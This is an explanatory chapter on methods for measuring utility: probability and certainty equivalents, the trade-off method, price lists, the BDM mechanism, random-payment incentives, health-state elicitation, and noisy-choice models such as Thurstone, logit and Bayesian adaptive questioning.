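Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof also provides a way to measure utility. It assigns a utility to each outcome by finding a lottery that the agent considers exactly as good, and an experimenter can look for that lottery by asking the agent to choose between the outcome and different lotteries. Economists call this *elicitation*. The methods differ in which part of the question the experimenter adjusts and in what they assume about the agent. We already know the square-root agent's utility function, so we can check whether each method recovers it.

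### Adjusting the chance or the sum

The *probability-equivalent method* follows the proof directly. The experimenter offers a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery, and adjusts the chance of the better prize until the agent is indifferent. If the lottery pays $100 or nothing, the square-root agent answers 0.5 for a sure $25, 0.7 for $49 and 0.8 for $64, which are all correct points on its utility curve.

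The *certainty-equivalent method* fixes the lottery and adjusts the sure sum. The sum at which the agent is indifferent is the lottery's *certainty equivalent*, and it must have the same utility as the lottery. Experimenters often use only even chances and halve the scale repeatedly:

- An even chance of $100 or nothing is as good as $25, so $25 has a utility of 0.5.
- An even chance of $25 or nothing is as good as $6.25, so $6.25 has a utility of 0.25.
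- An even chance of $100 or $25 is as good as $56.25, so $56.25 has a utility of 0.75.

Four more questions would find the amounts with utilities 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The first answer becomes a prize in the next two questions, so a mistake in it affects their answers too. Probability equivalents don't have this problem, because no question uses the answer to another.

Asking people to rate each outcome from 0 to 100 would be quicker, but we have no reason to expect these ratings to be the numbers whose expected value matches the person's choices, as Wakker and Deneffe point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. Ruth might rate $30 at 30 and still choose among lotteries as though its utility were 0.55.

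Probability equivalents and certainty equivalents give the correct utilities if the agent maximises expected utility and makes no errors. Both methods calculate utility from the stated probabilities, so they depend on the agent treating a probability of 0.5 as 0.5.

### How probability weighting distorts the answers

Suppose an agent has the same utilities as the square-root agent but follows rank-dependent utility, with w(0.5) = 0.42 and w(0.65) about 0.5. Such weights are realistic, since Wakker and Deneffe report that people on average choose as though probabilities above about a third were smaller than they are and probabilities below a third were larger.

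For this agent, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a value of 0.42. Its certainty equivalent is $17.64, because √17.64 / 10 = 0.42. An experimenter who assumes expected utility will give $17.64 a utility of 0.5. If the experimenter also assumes that the utility of x dollars is x/100 raised to a fixed power a, then

0.1764ᵃ = 0.5, so a is about 0.40

The true exponent is 0.5. The probability-equivalent method does worse. The agent finds $25 as good as a chance p of $100 when w(p) = 0.5, so it answers 0.65, and the experimenter calculates

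0.25ᵃ = 0.65, so a is about 0.31

In both cases, the experimenter attributes all the agent's caution to its utilities, when some of it comes from the weights. The two estimates also differ, even though the agent answered both questions accurately.

A further question can expose the problem. If the experimenter continues halving, the agent's answers imply a supposed utility of 0.25 for $3.11 and 0.75 for $44.04. An even chance of $44.04 or $3.11 should then have a utility of 0.5, the same as $17.64. But the agent's certainty equivalent for that lottery is $14.52, so its answers can't all fit expected utility.

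Ramsey's method of halving doesn't avoid the distortion. An agent with these weights would pass his test for a fair coin, because it doesn't care which side of the coin carries the better prize. But if the worse prize has a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1, an outcome that the agent finds as good as the bet has a utility of 0.42, not the ½ that Ramsey's method assigns.

One remedy is to use a chance of one third instead of one half, because people on average don't distort a chance of one third. Wakker and Deneffe note that this doesn't help with individuals who differ from the average. Another remedy is the *lottery-equivalent method*, which compares two risky options. For example, the experimenter can look for the chance of $100 that a person finds as good as a 50 per cent chance of $25. This avoids any special attraction of certainty, but the calculation still uses the stated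 probabilities.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed the *trade-off method* so that the probabilities cancel out. The experimenter chooses two reference amounts, say $4 and $9, and a starting amount of $16, then asks the agent to compare two bets on the same coin:

- x₁ if it lands heads, $4 if it lands tails.
- $16 if it lands heads, $9 if it lands tails.

The first bet pays $5 less on tails, so the agent needs more on heads to make up for it. The square-root agent is indifferent when x₁ is $25. The experimenter then replaces the $16 with $25 and asks again. The agent answers $36, and then $49 when the $25 is replaced with $36.

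If the agent maximises expected utility, its first answer means that

½u(x₁) + ½u(4) = ½u(16) + ½u(9)

which we can rearrange as

u(x₁) − u(16) = u(9) − u(4)

The second answer gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(9) − u(4), and the third gives the same difference for the next step. We don't know the size of u(9) − u(4), but it is the same each time, so $16, $25, $36 and $49 are equally spaced in utility. If we set u($16) = 0 and u($49) = 1, then $25 has utility ⅓ and $36 has utility ⅔. On the agent's original scale, the four utilities are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

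Now suppose the agent weights probabilities. In every bet, the amount on heads is larger than the amount on tails, so heads always has a weight of w(0.5), which we can shorten to w, and tails has a weight of 1 − w. The first answer now means that

w[u(x₁) − u(16)] = (1 − w)[u(9) − u(4)]

The right-hand side and w are the same for every question, so the steps in utility must still be equal. With w = 0.42, the agent answers $28.95, $45.72 and $66.31. It demands larger amounts than before because it gives heads less weight. But the square roots of the four amounts are evenly spaced (4, 5.38, 6.76 and 8.14), so an exponent of 0.5 fits the answers exactly.

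| Question | Answer without weighting | Answer with weighting | Exponent inferred from the answer with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sure sum is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing? | $25 | $17.64 | 0.40 |
| What chance of $100 is as good as $25? | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Trade-off questions, starting from $16 | $25, $36, $49 | $28.95, $45.72, $66.31 | 0.50 |

This works only if the reference amounts are both below or both above the amounts the experimenter wants to measure. If the series had started at $1, heads would have paid the smaller prize in some bets and the larger in others, so its weight would have changed.

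Because w cancels out, the experimenter doesn't need to know it. Any event can replace the coin, such as an operation succeeding. The experimenter can even tell the agent that it will "probably" receive the first prize, as long as the agent interprets the word the same way each time.

The method also works for the person in the previous section who expected rain but valued money half as much when it rained. We can measure the spacing of that person's utilities in the rain by varying the prize for rain, and do the same for dry weather. We still can't compare the two scales, so we can't tell how likely the person thinks rain is.

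This robustness has drawbacks. The agent has to consider two risky options instead of one, and the experimenter needs an extra question to obtain the same number of utilities. The experimenter also can't choose in advance where the series will end. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors in each answer are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth amount to be three times the error in the first. People may also be tempted to add the same sum every time, as 16 of 81 did in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments. Some of them may have had evenly spaced utilities, but the experimenter can't distinguish them from people who just wanted an easy rule.

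### Finding indifference through plain choices

Few people could say offhand what chance of $100 is exactly as good as $49, but they can more easily choose between $49 and a particular gamble. A series of such choices can narrow down the answer. In *bisection*, each question tests the middle of the remaining range. The square-root agent prefers $49 to a 50 per cent chance of $100, but prefers a 75 per cent chance to $49. It then rejects chances of 62.5 and 68.75 per cent and accepts one of about 71.9 per cent. After these five choices, we know that the utility of $49 is between 0.687 and 0.719. Each further choice halves the range, but a single mistake by the agent would permanently exclude the true value.

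A *price list* contains all the questions from the start. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options had a 10 per cent chance of the higher prize. This chance rose by 10 percentage points with each row, so in the last row B paid $3.85 for certain.

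Someone who cared only about the average payment would choose A in the first four rows and B in the rest. The square-root agent doesn't switch to B until the seventh row. In the sixth row, the average square root of the payment is 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B. In the seventh, the averages are 1.37 and 1.47. Holt and Laury chose the prizes so that a person who picks A six times has an exponent between 0.32 and 0.59.

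The result is a range, and it depends on the assumptions that utility is a power of money and that the person doesn't weight probabilities, since weighting could move the switch to another row. About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants chose A more than four times when the stakes were low. In their first list, 28 of the 212 participants returned to A at least once after choosing B, which no utility function could fit exactly.

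### Paying for the answers

Savage accepted questions about imaginary choices as a compromise, but Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman insisted on "actual reactions to actual stimuli" in a 1942 paper quoted by Moscati. Holt and Laury's results partly support them. They multiplied all the prizes by 20 and asked some people to imagine the larger sums, while others played for cash. About 40 per cent of people chose A at least six times, both in the original list and with the larger imaginary prizes. When the larger prizes were real, 62 per cent did.

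This also matters for the shape of the utility function. Multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility of the square-root agent by √20, so the agent still switches in the same row. Agents with other power functions also switch in the same row after the change. The imaginary choices were consistent with a power function, but the choices for cash were not.

If an experiment pays real money for every answer, the answers can affect each other. Someone who chooses between a left shoe and an apple, and also between a right shoe and a banana, may take both shoes despite preferring either fruit to a single shoe. In an example from Ohio State University, a person who dislikes risk chooses a stock over a safe treasury bill every time, because a collection of stocks may be quite safe.

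Earlier winnings can also change later answers. Suppose the square-root agent applies its formula to its total earnings. If it has earned nothing so far, an even chance of $64 or $0 is worth $16 to it. If it has already earned $36, the same gamble gives it a total of $100 or $36, which is as good as a certain total of $64, so the gamble is now worth $28.

Experimenters therefore often let the agent answer every question, then draw one at random and pay only for that one. Wallis's solution for Savage's hot man worked on the same principle. Suppose the agent prefers $30 to the coin toss but says the opposite. If the experimenter draws this question, the agent gets the coin toss, which it likes less. If the experimenter draws any other question, the lie makes no difference. So the agent has no reason to lie if its preferences satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that it never prefers a set of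 answers that gives it something worse in one draw and nothing better in any other. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proved that if we assume only monotonicity, paying for one random question is essentially the only payment scheme that makes honesty optimal.

The argument only works if the agent's answers don't affect which questions come later. The trade-off method violates this condition because the $25 from the first answer becomes a prize in the second question. An agent that realised this could say $60 instead and get better bets later. Bisection has a similar weakness, since the agent may be able to get better offers by changing its answers.

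### Naming a price

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method*, introduced a procedure that gives an agent a reason to state truthfully the lowest price at which it would sell a lottery. The experimenter gives the agent the lottery and asks for this price. A random device then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the agent sells the lottery for the offer rather than the stated price. Otherwise, it keeps the lottery and plays it.

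Suppose the square-root agent owns an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth $25 to it. If it asks for $40 and the offer is $30, it keeps a lottery worth $25 instead of getting $30. If it asks for $15 and the offer is $20, it sells a lottery worth $25 for $20. When the offer is below both the true value and the named price, or above both, naming the wrong price changes nothing. So the agent can't do better than to ask for exactly $25. Asking for more can't raise the amount it receives, as it could in ordinary bargaining.

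But the incentive to be accurate can be weak. If the offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the agent's expected utility is 0.708 when it asks for $25 and 0.698 when it asks for $40. Exaggerating by $15 therefore lowers its expected utility only as much as cutting a sure payment from about $50.20 to $48.70 would.

People also find the procedure confusing. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) recommends presenting it as a list of simple choices. For every possible offer, the agent chooses between the money and the lottery. The experimenter then draws one row at random, and the agent receives what they chose in that row. The named price is the amount in the row where the agent switches. Described this way, the procedure is a price list, and the argument for honesty is the same.

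In a study of healthy snack bars, *Quick and easy?* (2020) found no significant difference between the values people gave under the two procedures, but people found the list easier to understand.

In practice, the range of possible offers affects the prices people name, though it should make no difference to an honest seller. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the highest possible offer tends to influence these prices. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, a study of how much people would pay for things, describes growing evidence of the same kind. One proposed explanation is that the range temporarily changes how much people value the item. If so, they may be reporting their preferences honestly, but these aren't the preferences the experimenter wanted to measure.

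### When random payment changes the answers

The pricing procedure can fail even when agents understand it perfectly. In *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, Karni and Safra (1987) proved that the design used in many experiments reveals an agent's certainty equivalents if and only if the agent's preferences fit expected utility theory.

The difficulty arises if Ruth violates independence. Suppose she takes a certain $30 over an even chance of $100, but prefers the gamble when a second coin toss halves her chance of winning each prize. Now suppose we use that second toss to decide whether to honour her answer or give her nothing. If she considers her overall chances, she will say she wants the gamble, although she would take the $30 if there were no second toss.

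The same thing happens when an agent names a price. The agent for whom every dollar has the same utility, but who squares the chance of the better prize, values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25. Suppose the offers are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the agent treats the whole procedure, including the random offer, as one large lottery.

To find its best price, we measure money in units of $100 and let s be the price it names. It ends up with nothing only if it keeps the lottery and loses, which has a probability of s/2. So its chance of getting at least x is 1 − s/2 for any positive x up to s. For a larger x, its chance is s/2 + (1 − x), which combines winning the lottery with receiving an offer of at least x. Squaring these chances and adding them up over all values of x gives the procedure a value of

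s(1 − s/2)² + ⅓[(1 − s/2)³ − (s/2)³]

This is highest when s² − 3s + 1 = 0, which makes s about 0.38. The agent should therefore ask for about $38, although it would rather have $26 than the lottery. If the offers ranged only from $0 to $50, its best price would be $50.

This agent would also appear to contradict itself. Given a direct choice, it takes $30 over the lottery, but it names a price of $38 for the lottery and only $30 for a sure $30. Experimenters had observed many such *preference reversals*, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Karni and Safra showed that this pattern, which had seemed to be evidence against transitive preferences, could come from transitive preferences that violate independence, because the price an agent names need not be its certainty equivalent. *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism and Nonexpected Utility* (1990) later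 proposed tests of this explanation, including one that could recover a rank-dependent agent's utilities and weights.

This argument depends on the agent combining the draw of the question with the risks inside each option, as the reduction axiom requires. An agent that considers each row on its own will ask for $25, even if it violates independence. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, explain this with the economist Uzi Segal's result that anyone who satisfies monotonicity and reduction must also satisfy independence. So if people violate independence, we can trust random payment only to the extent that they don't follow reduction.

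To find out whether they do, Brown and Healy gave people a list of 20 choices between an even chance of $10 or $5 and a chance of $15 that rose from 5 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. One group of 60 knew that a random row would count. Another group of 60 saw the same list but knew that only row 14 would count. In that row, 52 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second took the riskier option, the chance of $15. When Brown and Healy showed the rows on separate screens in random order, the figures were 59 and 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest that a list encourages people to see all the rows as one decision.

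The evidence for this is only moderate. The difference in the list experiment was barely significant (p = 0.04), and a rough calculation from the two experiments' regression results gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between them. Separate screens also made people look less consistent. A third of those who saw separate screens switched back to the safer option at least once as the riskier one improved, compared with a twentieth of those who saw a list. Brown and Healy argue that these inconsistencies are real and that the list hides them.

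Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list. We would expect Ruth to do the same, since a sure payment is no longer sure when the experimenter may draw a different row. Brown and Healy's random payment instead made people more cautious, but neither of their options in row 14 was certain. Both results are reasons for an experimenter who suspects violations of independence to ask a few people just one question each and compare their answers with everyone else's.

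### Health and other outcomes

The outcomes don't have to be money, but some of these methods require outcomes that the experimenter can adjust. A lottery over illnesses has a certainty equivalent only if some illness is exactly as bad as the lottery. The probability-equivalent method is more flexible because only the chance has to vary. We can use it to compare jobs, houses or symptoms, given a best and a worst outcome.

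Health researchers use a method called the *standard gamble*. Suppose a person with chronic pain can either live with it or have a treatment that cures some patients and kills the rest. If the person is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 80 per cent, life with the pain has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Some states may be worse than death. If a person is indifferent between immediate death and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of such a state and a 20 per cent chance of full health, the state has a utility of −0.25.

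Probability weighting can also distort these figures. A patient with the weights in our earlier example would answer 0.65 for a state whose true utility is 0.5. Curing that state would then appear to add 0.35 instead of 0.5, so a health service that relied on the answer would undervalue the cure.

Measuring the patient's weights with money could correct for this only if the weights are the same for money and health. Canjels and Peters (1990), in *Testing the Rank-Order Approach to Utility for Money and Health States*, designed a preliminary experiment to examine how much the weights depend on the prizes.

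Another method, the *time trade-off*, involves no risk. People say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in a worse state. If the answer is four, the state gets a score of 0.4. This scoring assumes that each year of life adds the same utility. If the utility of a lifespan were proportional to the square root of its length, the right score would be √4 / √10, or about 0.63.

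Wakker and Deneffe used the trade-off method to measure the utility of years of life without making this assumption. They asked people to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. With the first disease, the usual operation would give them five years and a new one only two. With the second disease, the usual operation would give them six years, and they had to say how many years the new one must give for the two operations to be equally good overall. The answer replaced the six years in the next question, and so on. Participants knew only that the first disease affected about 66 per cent of older patients, and that their own chance of having it was probably lower.

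The 41 people in the final analysis gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each step represents an equal gain in utility, but the steps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so an extra year was worth less to these people the longer they already expected to live.

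## Choosing questions and fitting a utility function when answers are noisy

Every choice an agent makes is inconsistent with some utility functions. If the agent never makes mistakes, we can discard those functions permanently, so a good question lets us discard about half of the remaining functions whichever way the agent answers.

Bisection does this for a single utility. In the previous section, five choices narrowed the square-root agent's utility for $49 to 1/32 of its possible range. Seven choices would narrow it to 1/128 of that range, from 0.695 to 0.703. No other set of seven questions could guarantee a narrower range, because seven two-way choices can produce only 2⁷ = 128 patterns of answers.

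### Cutting down a set of functions

Now suppose we want the utilities of $36 and $64, which we call a and b. If the agent prefers more money to less, a is between 0 and b, and b is at most 1. On a graph of a against b, the possible pairs fill a triangle. We offer the square-root agent a choice between $36 and an even chance of $64 or nothing, and it takes the $36. So a is more than b/2, which removes half the triangle. Next we offer $64 or a 70 per cent chance of $100. It takes the $64, so b is more than 0.7, and only about a quarter of the triangle remains.

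Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so every choice between lotteries makes a straight cut through the set of possible utility functions. With three unknown utilities, this set is a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts it with a plane. Such a solid is a polyhedron, so methods that use its geometry to choose questions are called *polyhedral methods*.

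The angle of each cut affects how much area it removes. If our second question had offered $36 or a 52 per cent chance of $64, the cut would have been almost parallel to the first, and the agent's answer would have removed only 4 per cent of the remaining area.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the best-known polyhedral method, which Toubia and colleagues developed to find out how customers value the features of a product. It finds a central point of the remaining set and the direction in which the set is longest, then looks for two products such that the customer's choice between them will cut the set through that point, roughly across that direction. This works well in practice, but the products don't always allow a cut at the intended angle, so successive cuts can be nearly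 parallel. Nobody had proved that the method always converges to the true function.

Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first and then construct questions that make them. In each round, they find the smallest ball that contains the remaining set and cut through its centre once for each unknown, with all the cuts at right angles to each other. With n unknowns, each round of n questions multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/n). This factor is 0.71 for two unknowns and 0.95 for ten, so with ten unknowns it could take 140 questions to guarantee half the original radius. This is a worst case, and the set may shrink much faster.

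The resulting questions can be hard to answer. In one of their examples, the prizes range from 0 to 4. The first question offers either a 75.1 per cent chance of 0.5, or a 24.6 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 0.3 per cent chance of 2.5. Few people could be confident of their answer, yet the method assumes respondents never make mistakes.

Even correct answers can mislead us if we approximate a curved utility function by joining points with straight lines. Wei and colleagues consider an agent with the utility function 1 − (x − 1)² for sums between 0 and 1. It prefers 0.3 for certain, which has a utility of 0.51, to a 55 per cent chance of 0.5 and otherwise 0.1, which has an expected utility of 0.498. But if utility rose in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.5, the utility of 0.3 would be halfway between the utilities of those two sums, and the gamble would be better. An experimenter who relied on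 the straight line would have to conclude that the agent prefers less money to more. Wei and colleagues avoid this by using only prizes at the points where the lines meet, and they add more of these points as they ask more questions.

### Deciding while the function is uncertain

Sometimes we have to choose on an agent's behalf before we have finished asking questions. Suppose Ruth's adviser has to choose for her between $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The adviser knows only that Ruth's utility for $30 is between 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1.

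One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The $30 might be worth only 0.4, while the coin toss is worth 0.5 under every remaining function, so this rule selects the toss. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the alternative is smallest. The toss could leave Ruth as much as 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 worse off than the $30, while the $30 could leave her at most 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 worse off than the toss, so this rule selects the $30.

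The maximum regret also helps the adviser decide when to stop. If a possible loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the adviser can stop asking questions. If it isn't, testing whether the utility of the $30 is above 0.5 would settle which option to choose. Halving the range isn't always the best approach. Here it would mean testing whether the utility is above 0.6, and a "no" would leave the adviser still unsure what to choose. In this example, the 0.5 question amounts to asking Ruth which option she wants. An adviser comparing thousands of insurance policies can't ask about each one, but a few questions about simple lotteries might show that one policy is close to the best under every remaining utility function.

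Both rules compare numbers from different utility functions, so they depend on how we scale those functions. If we give $30 a utility of 1 under every function instead of fixing the utility of $100, the coin toss has an expected utility between 0.625 and 1.25. The worst-case rule now selects the $30, although we have learned nothing new about Ruth.

### When answers vary

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. With polyhedral methods, as with bisection, a single mistake can rule out the true utility function. Some polyhedral methods allow for a limited number of wrong answers, but *random utility models*, in which each option's utility includes a random part, are more common.

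The idea comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), was interested in how people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. He supposed that a sample doesn't always make the same impression on a judge, and that the judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. Suppose the impression made by sample x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μx and standard deviation σx, and similarly for y. If the two impressions vary independently, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The judge picks x when this difference is positive, so

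P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The impressions may not be independent. For example, a judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples. If their correlation is r, we subtract 2rσxσy from the sum under the square root.

In the simplest version, all the standard deviations are equal, and we can use their common value as the unit of the scale. If a judge prefers x to y 76 per cent of the time, x is one unit above y. If the judge also prefers y to z 76 per cent of the time, x is two units above z, so the judge should prefer x to z 92 per cent of the time, which we can test. Thurstone calculated that we need at least five samples if each has its own standard deviation and all pairs share an unknown correlation, because four samples would give us seven unknowns and only six observed proportions.

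Economists more often use the *logit* model, which assumes a different distribution for the random part. Let the utility of x be u(x) + εx/β, where εx is a random error and β measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in utility. The errors are independent, and the probability that an error is below e is exp(−exp(−e)). This is an *extreme value* distribution. If we write d for β(u(x) − u(y)), the agent chooses x when εy is below εx + d. For a given εx, the probability of this is exp(−te⁻ᵈ), where t stands for exp(−εx). Since t has the density e⁻ᵗ, averaging over all its possible values gives

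P(x over y) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵗ exp(−te⁻ᵈ) dt = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the option with the higher utility.

Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, extends this to larger menus. The best of the other options also has an extreme value error, so we can treat it as a single rival. The probability of choosing an option is then exp(βu) for that option divided by the sum of exp(βu) over all options. According to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974: if choices follow this formula, the random part of utility must have an extreme value distribution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that language models pick each word, or part of a word, by the same formula. The model's internal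 scores replace utilities, and a setting called temperature replaces 1/β.

The two models make very similar predictions. If the judge prefers x to y and y to z, each 76 per cent of the time, the logit predicts that the judge will prefer x to z 91 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 92 per cent. Telling the models apart would take a couple of thousand repetitions.

### Fitting the parameters

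Researchers usually fit these models by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose Ruth takes $30 over the coin toss for $100 in 62 of 100 repetitions. Under the logit, the best fit satisfies

β(u($30) − 0.5) = ln(62/38) = 0.49

This doesn't determine her utility, because a slight preference with little noise would produce the same frequency as a stronger preference with more noise. A second question can separate them. If she takes $30 over a 40 per cent chance of $100 in 82 of 100 repetitions, then

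β(u($30) − 0.4) = ln(82/18) = 1.52

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.1β = 1.03, so β is about 10 and u($30) is about 0.55. When there are more questions than parameters, usually no parameter values match every frequency exactly. Maximum likelihood then picks the values that make the observed answers most probable.

### A scale made from noise

Ruth's utility for $30 has a meaning apart from the noise because we compared the $30 with lotteries. Thurstone's method also gives each sample a number on a scale with meaningful distances, but his judges never considered a lottery. The distances come entirely from how often the judges change their minds. He wrote that "the psychological scale is at best an artificial construct", and defined it as the spacing that makes the impressions normally distributed. He thought the definition was testable, because the spacing that works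 for one sample should also work for its neighbours.

This scale may not agree with one derived from lotteries. Suppose Ruth chooses dinner over a film 76 per cent of the time, and a concert over dinner 76 per cent of the time. On Thurstone's scale, dinner is halfway between the film and the concert. If dinner were also halfway between them in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, she would be indifferent between dinner and an even chance of the film or the concert. But she might strongly prefer dinner, which would be consistent with Thurstone's model, so we have to offer her the lottery to find out.

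There is also a reason to expect disagreement. If u($30) is 0.548, u($31) is 0.557 and β is 10, as Ruth's choices among lotteries suggest, the logit predicts that she will take $31 over $30 only 52 per cent of the time. But she would surely take the $31 every time, because the comparison is easy. From those choices, Thurstone's method would put the two sums extremely far apart. The amount of noise depends on how hard the options are to compare as well as how much they differ in value.

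The noise may come from disagreement between people rather than changes of mind. Thurstone extended his model to groups in which each judge compares each pair only once. A figure of 76 per cent might then mean that about three quarters of the judges firmly prefer x and the rest firmly prefer y. The distance on the scale would reflect that disagreement and tell us little about how strongly any judge prefers one sample to the other.

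### When noise hides risk aversion

Adding random errors to expected utilities can cause a more basic problem. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise $1. They use a standard family of utility functions,

u(m) = m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω)

where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. The square-root agent's preferences correspond to ω = 0.5. Without noise, an agent takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19 and the $5 if it is above. With noise, we would expect more risk-averse agents to take the gamble less often.

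A logit with β = 1 doesn't always predict this. The probability of taking the gamble falls from 87 per cent when ω is 0 to 22 per cent when ω is 0.75, but then rises to 33 per cent when ω is 2 and approaches 50 per cent as ω increases further. This happens because a high ω pushes all the utilities towards zero, which makes the differences between them small compared with the noise. The model therefore predicts that an extremely cautious agent will choose almost as if it were indifferent between the options.

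As a result, we can't always infer an agent's risk aversion from its choices. An agent that takes the gamble a third of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or 2, and no value of ω fits an agent that takes it only 5 per cent of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem arises for every pair of gambles where cautious agents prefer one and bold agents prefer the other, and for any independent, identically distributed errors, as long as the utilities come from this family or the exponential family, which is also common.

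Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to ω instead. In this *random parameter model*, the agent draws a new value of ω for each choice and then maximises expected utility exactly. It takes the gamble whenever the value it draws is below 0.19, which happens less often the higher its average ω is. They applied both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The usual random utility model gave an average ω of 0.66, and the random parameter model gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively.

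*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that letting the amount of noise vary doesn't fix the usual model for the same two families of utility functions, even if the noise differs between people and, within mild limits, between questions. In the paper's example, Anne has an ω of 0.8 and Bob has an ω of 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Anne takes $14 over an even chance of $6 or $22 slightly more often than Bob (64 per cent of the time against 63), as we would expect from her higher ω. If we triple all the prizes, the model predicts that Anne will take the safe option 68 per cent of the time and Bob 77 per cent. A researcher who saw only the choices at larger stakes could therefore conclude that Bob was more cautious than Anne.

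Sung and Wincelberg also find a weakness in the random parameter model. The gamble pays $14 on average, so an agent that is risk-averse at every value of ω it might draw would never choose it over the $14. Real people sometimes do, so researchers usually have to add a small chance of a random answer. Sung and Wincelberg prefer to keep the usual noise and change the utility functions, for example by using mixtures of two power functions, which don't have the problem. Buchanan and Foster also choose their utility formula to avoid it.

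Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think some of the criticism goes too far, because it isn't obvious that a more cautious person should take the safer option more often in every one of these choices. They propose a weaker requirement that some existing models meet, including one that adds the noise to certainty equivalents and uses exponential utility functions. Sung and Wincelberg find that moving the noise to certainty equivalents doesn't help under the stricter requirement. An estimate of risk aversion depends partly on where the researcher adds the noise, whichever requirement is right.

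### Learning from one answer at a time

Bayesian methods allow for mistakes without discarding any function completely. Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is x/100 raised to a power of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and that we consider the three equally likely. The agent takes $30 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under a logit with β = 10, the probability of this answer is 1/(1 + exp(−10(u($30) − 0.5))), which is different for each exponent. We multiply each exponent's prior probability by the probability of the answer, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

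| Exponent | Utility of $30 | Prior probability | Probability of taking the $30 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The answer would have ruled out the exponent of 0.8 if there were no noise, but here 0.8 remains possible, and later answers could make it the most likely of the three. Apesteguia and Ballester's problem doesn't arise, because all three functions assign a utility of 0 to $0 and 1 to $100, so a lower exponent always makes the $30 more attractive.

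We can now work out which question to ask next. A good question is one whose answer we can't predict now, but could predict much better if we knew the exponent. If we offered $30 or a 5 per cent chance of $100, the agent would almost certainly take the $30 whatever its exponent. At the other extreme, if every exponent predicted a 50 per cent chance of each answer, we couldn't predict the answer but would learn nothing from it. Researchers measure the expected information from a question in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question if both answers are equally likely and there is no noise:

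- $30 or a 5 per cent chance of $100: 0.01 bits.
- $30 or an even chance of $100 (the same question again): 0.16 bits.
- $20 or an even chance of $100: 0.19 bits.

So the last of these is the best. If the agent takes the $20, the probabilities of the three exponents become 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. If it takes the gamble, they become 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. We then compare the possible questions again, using the new probabilities.

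Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used this approach to estimate people's risk aversion, their *loss aversion* (the extra weight they give to losses) and the consistency of their choices. They call the method DOSE, for dynamically optimized sequential experimentation. They tested it on answers that 120 laboratory participants had already given to the same 140 questions. For each participant, DOSE picked a question, updated the probabilities using the person's recorded answer, and picked another. After 20 questions, its estimates differed from those based on all 140 answers by about 12 per cent on average, compared with 21 or 22 per cent when the questions came in random order. It took about 45 randomly ordered questions for loss aversion and 55 for risk aversion to match the accuracy of 20 DOSE questions.

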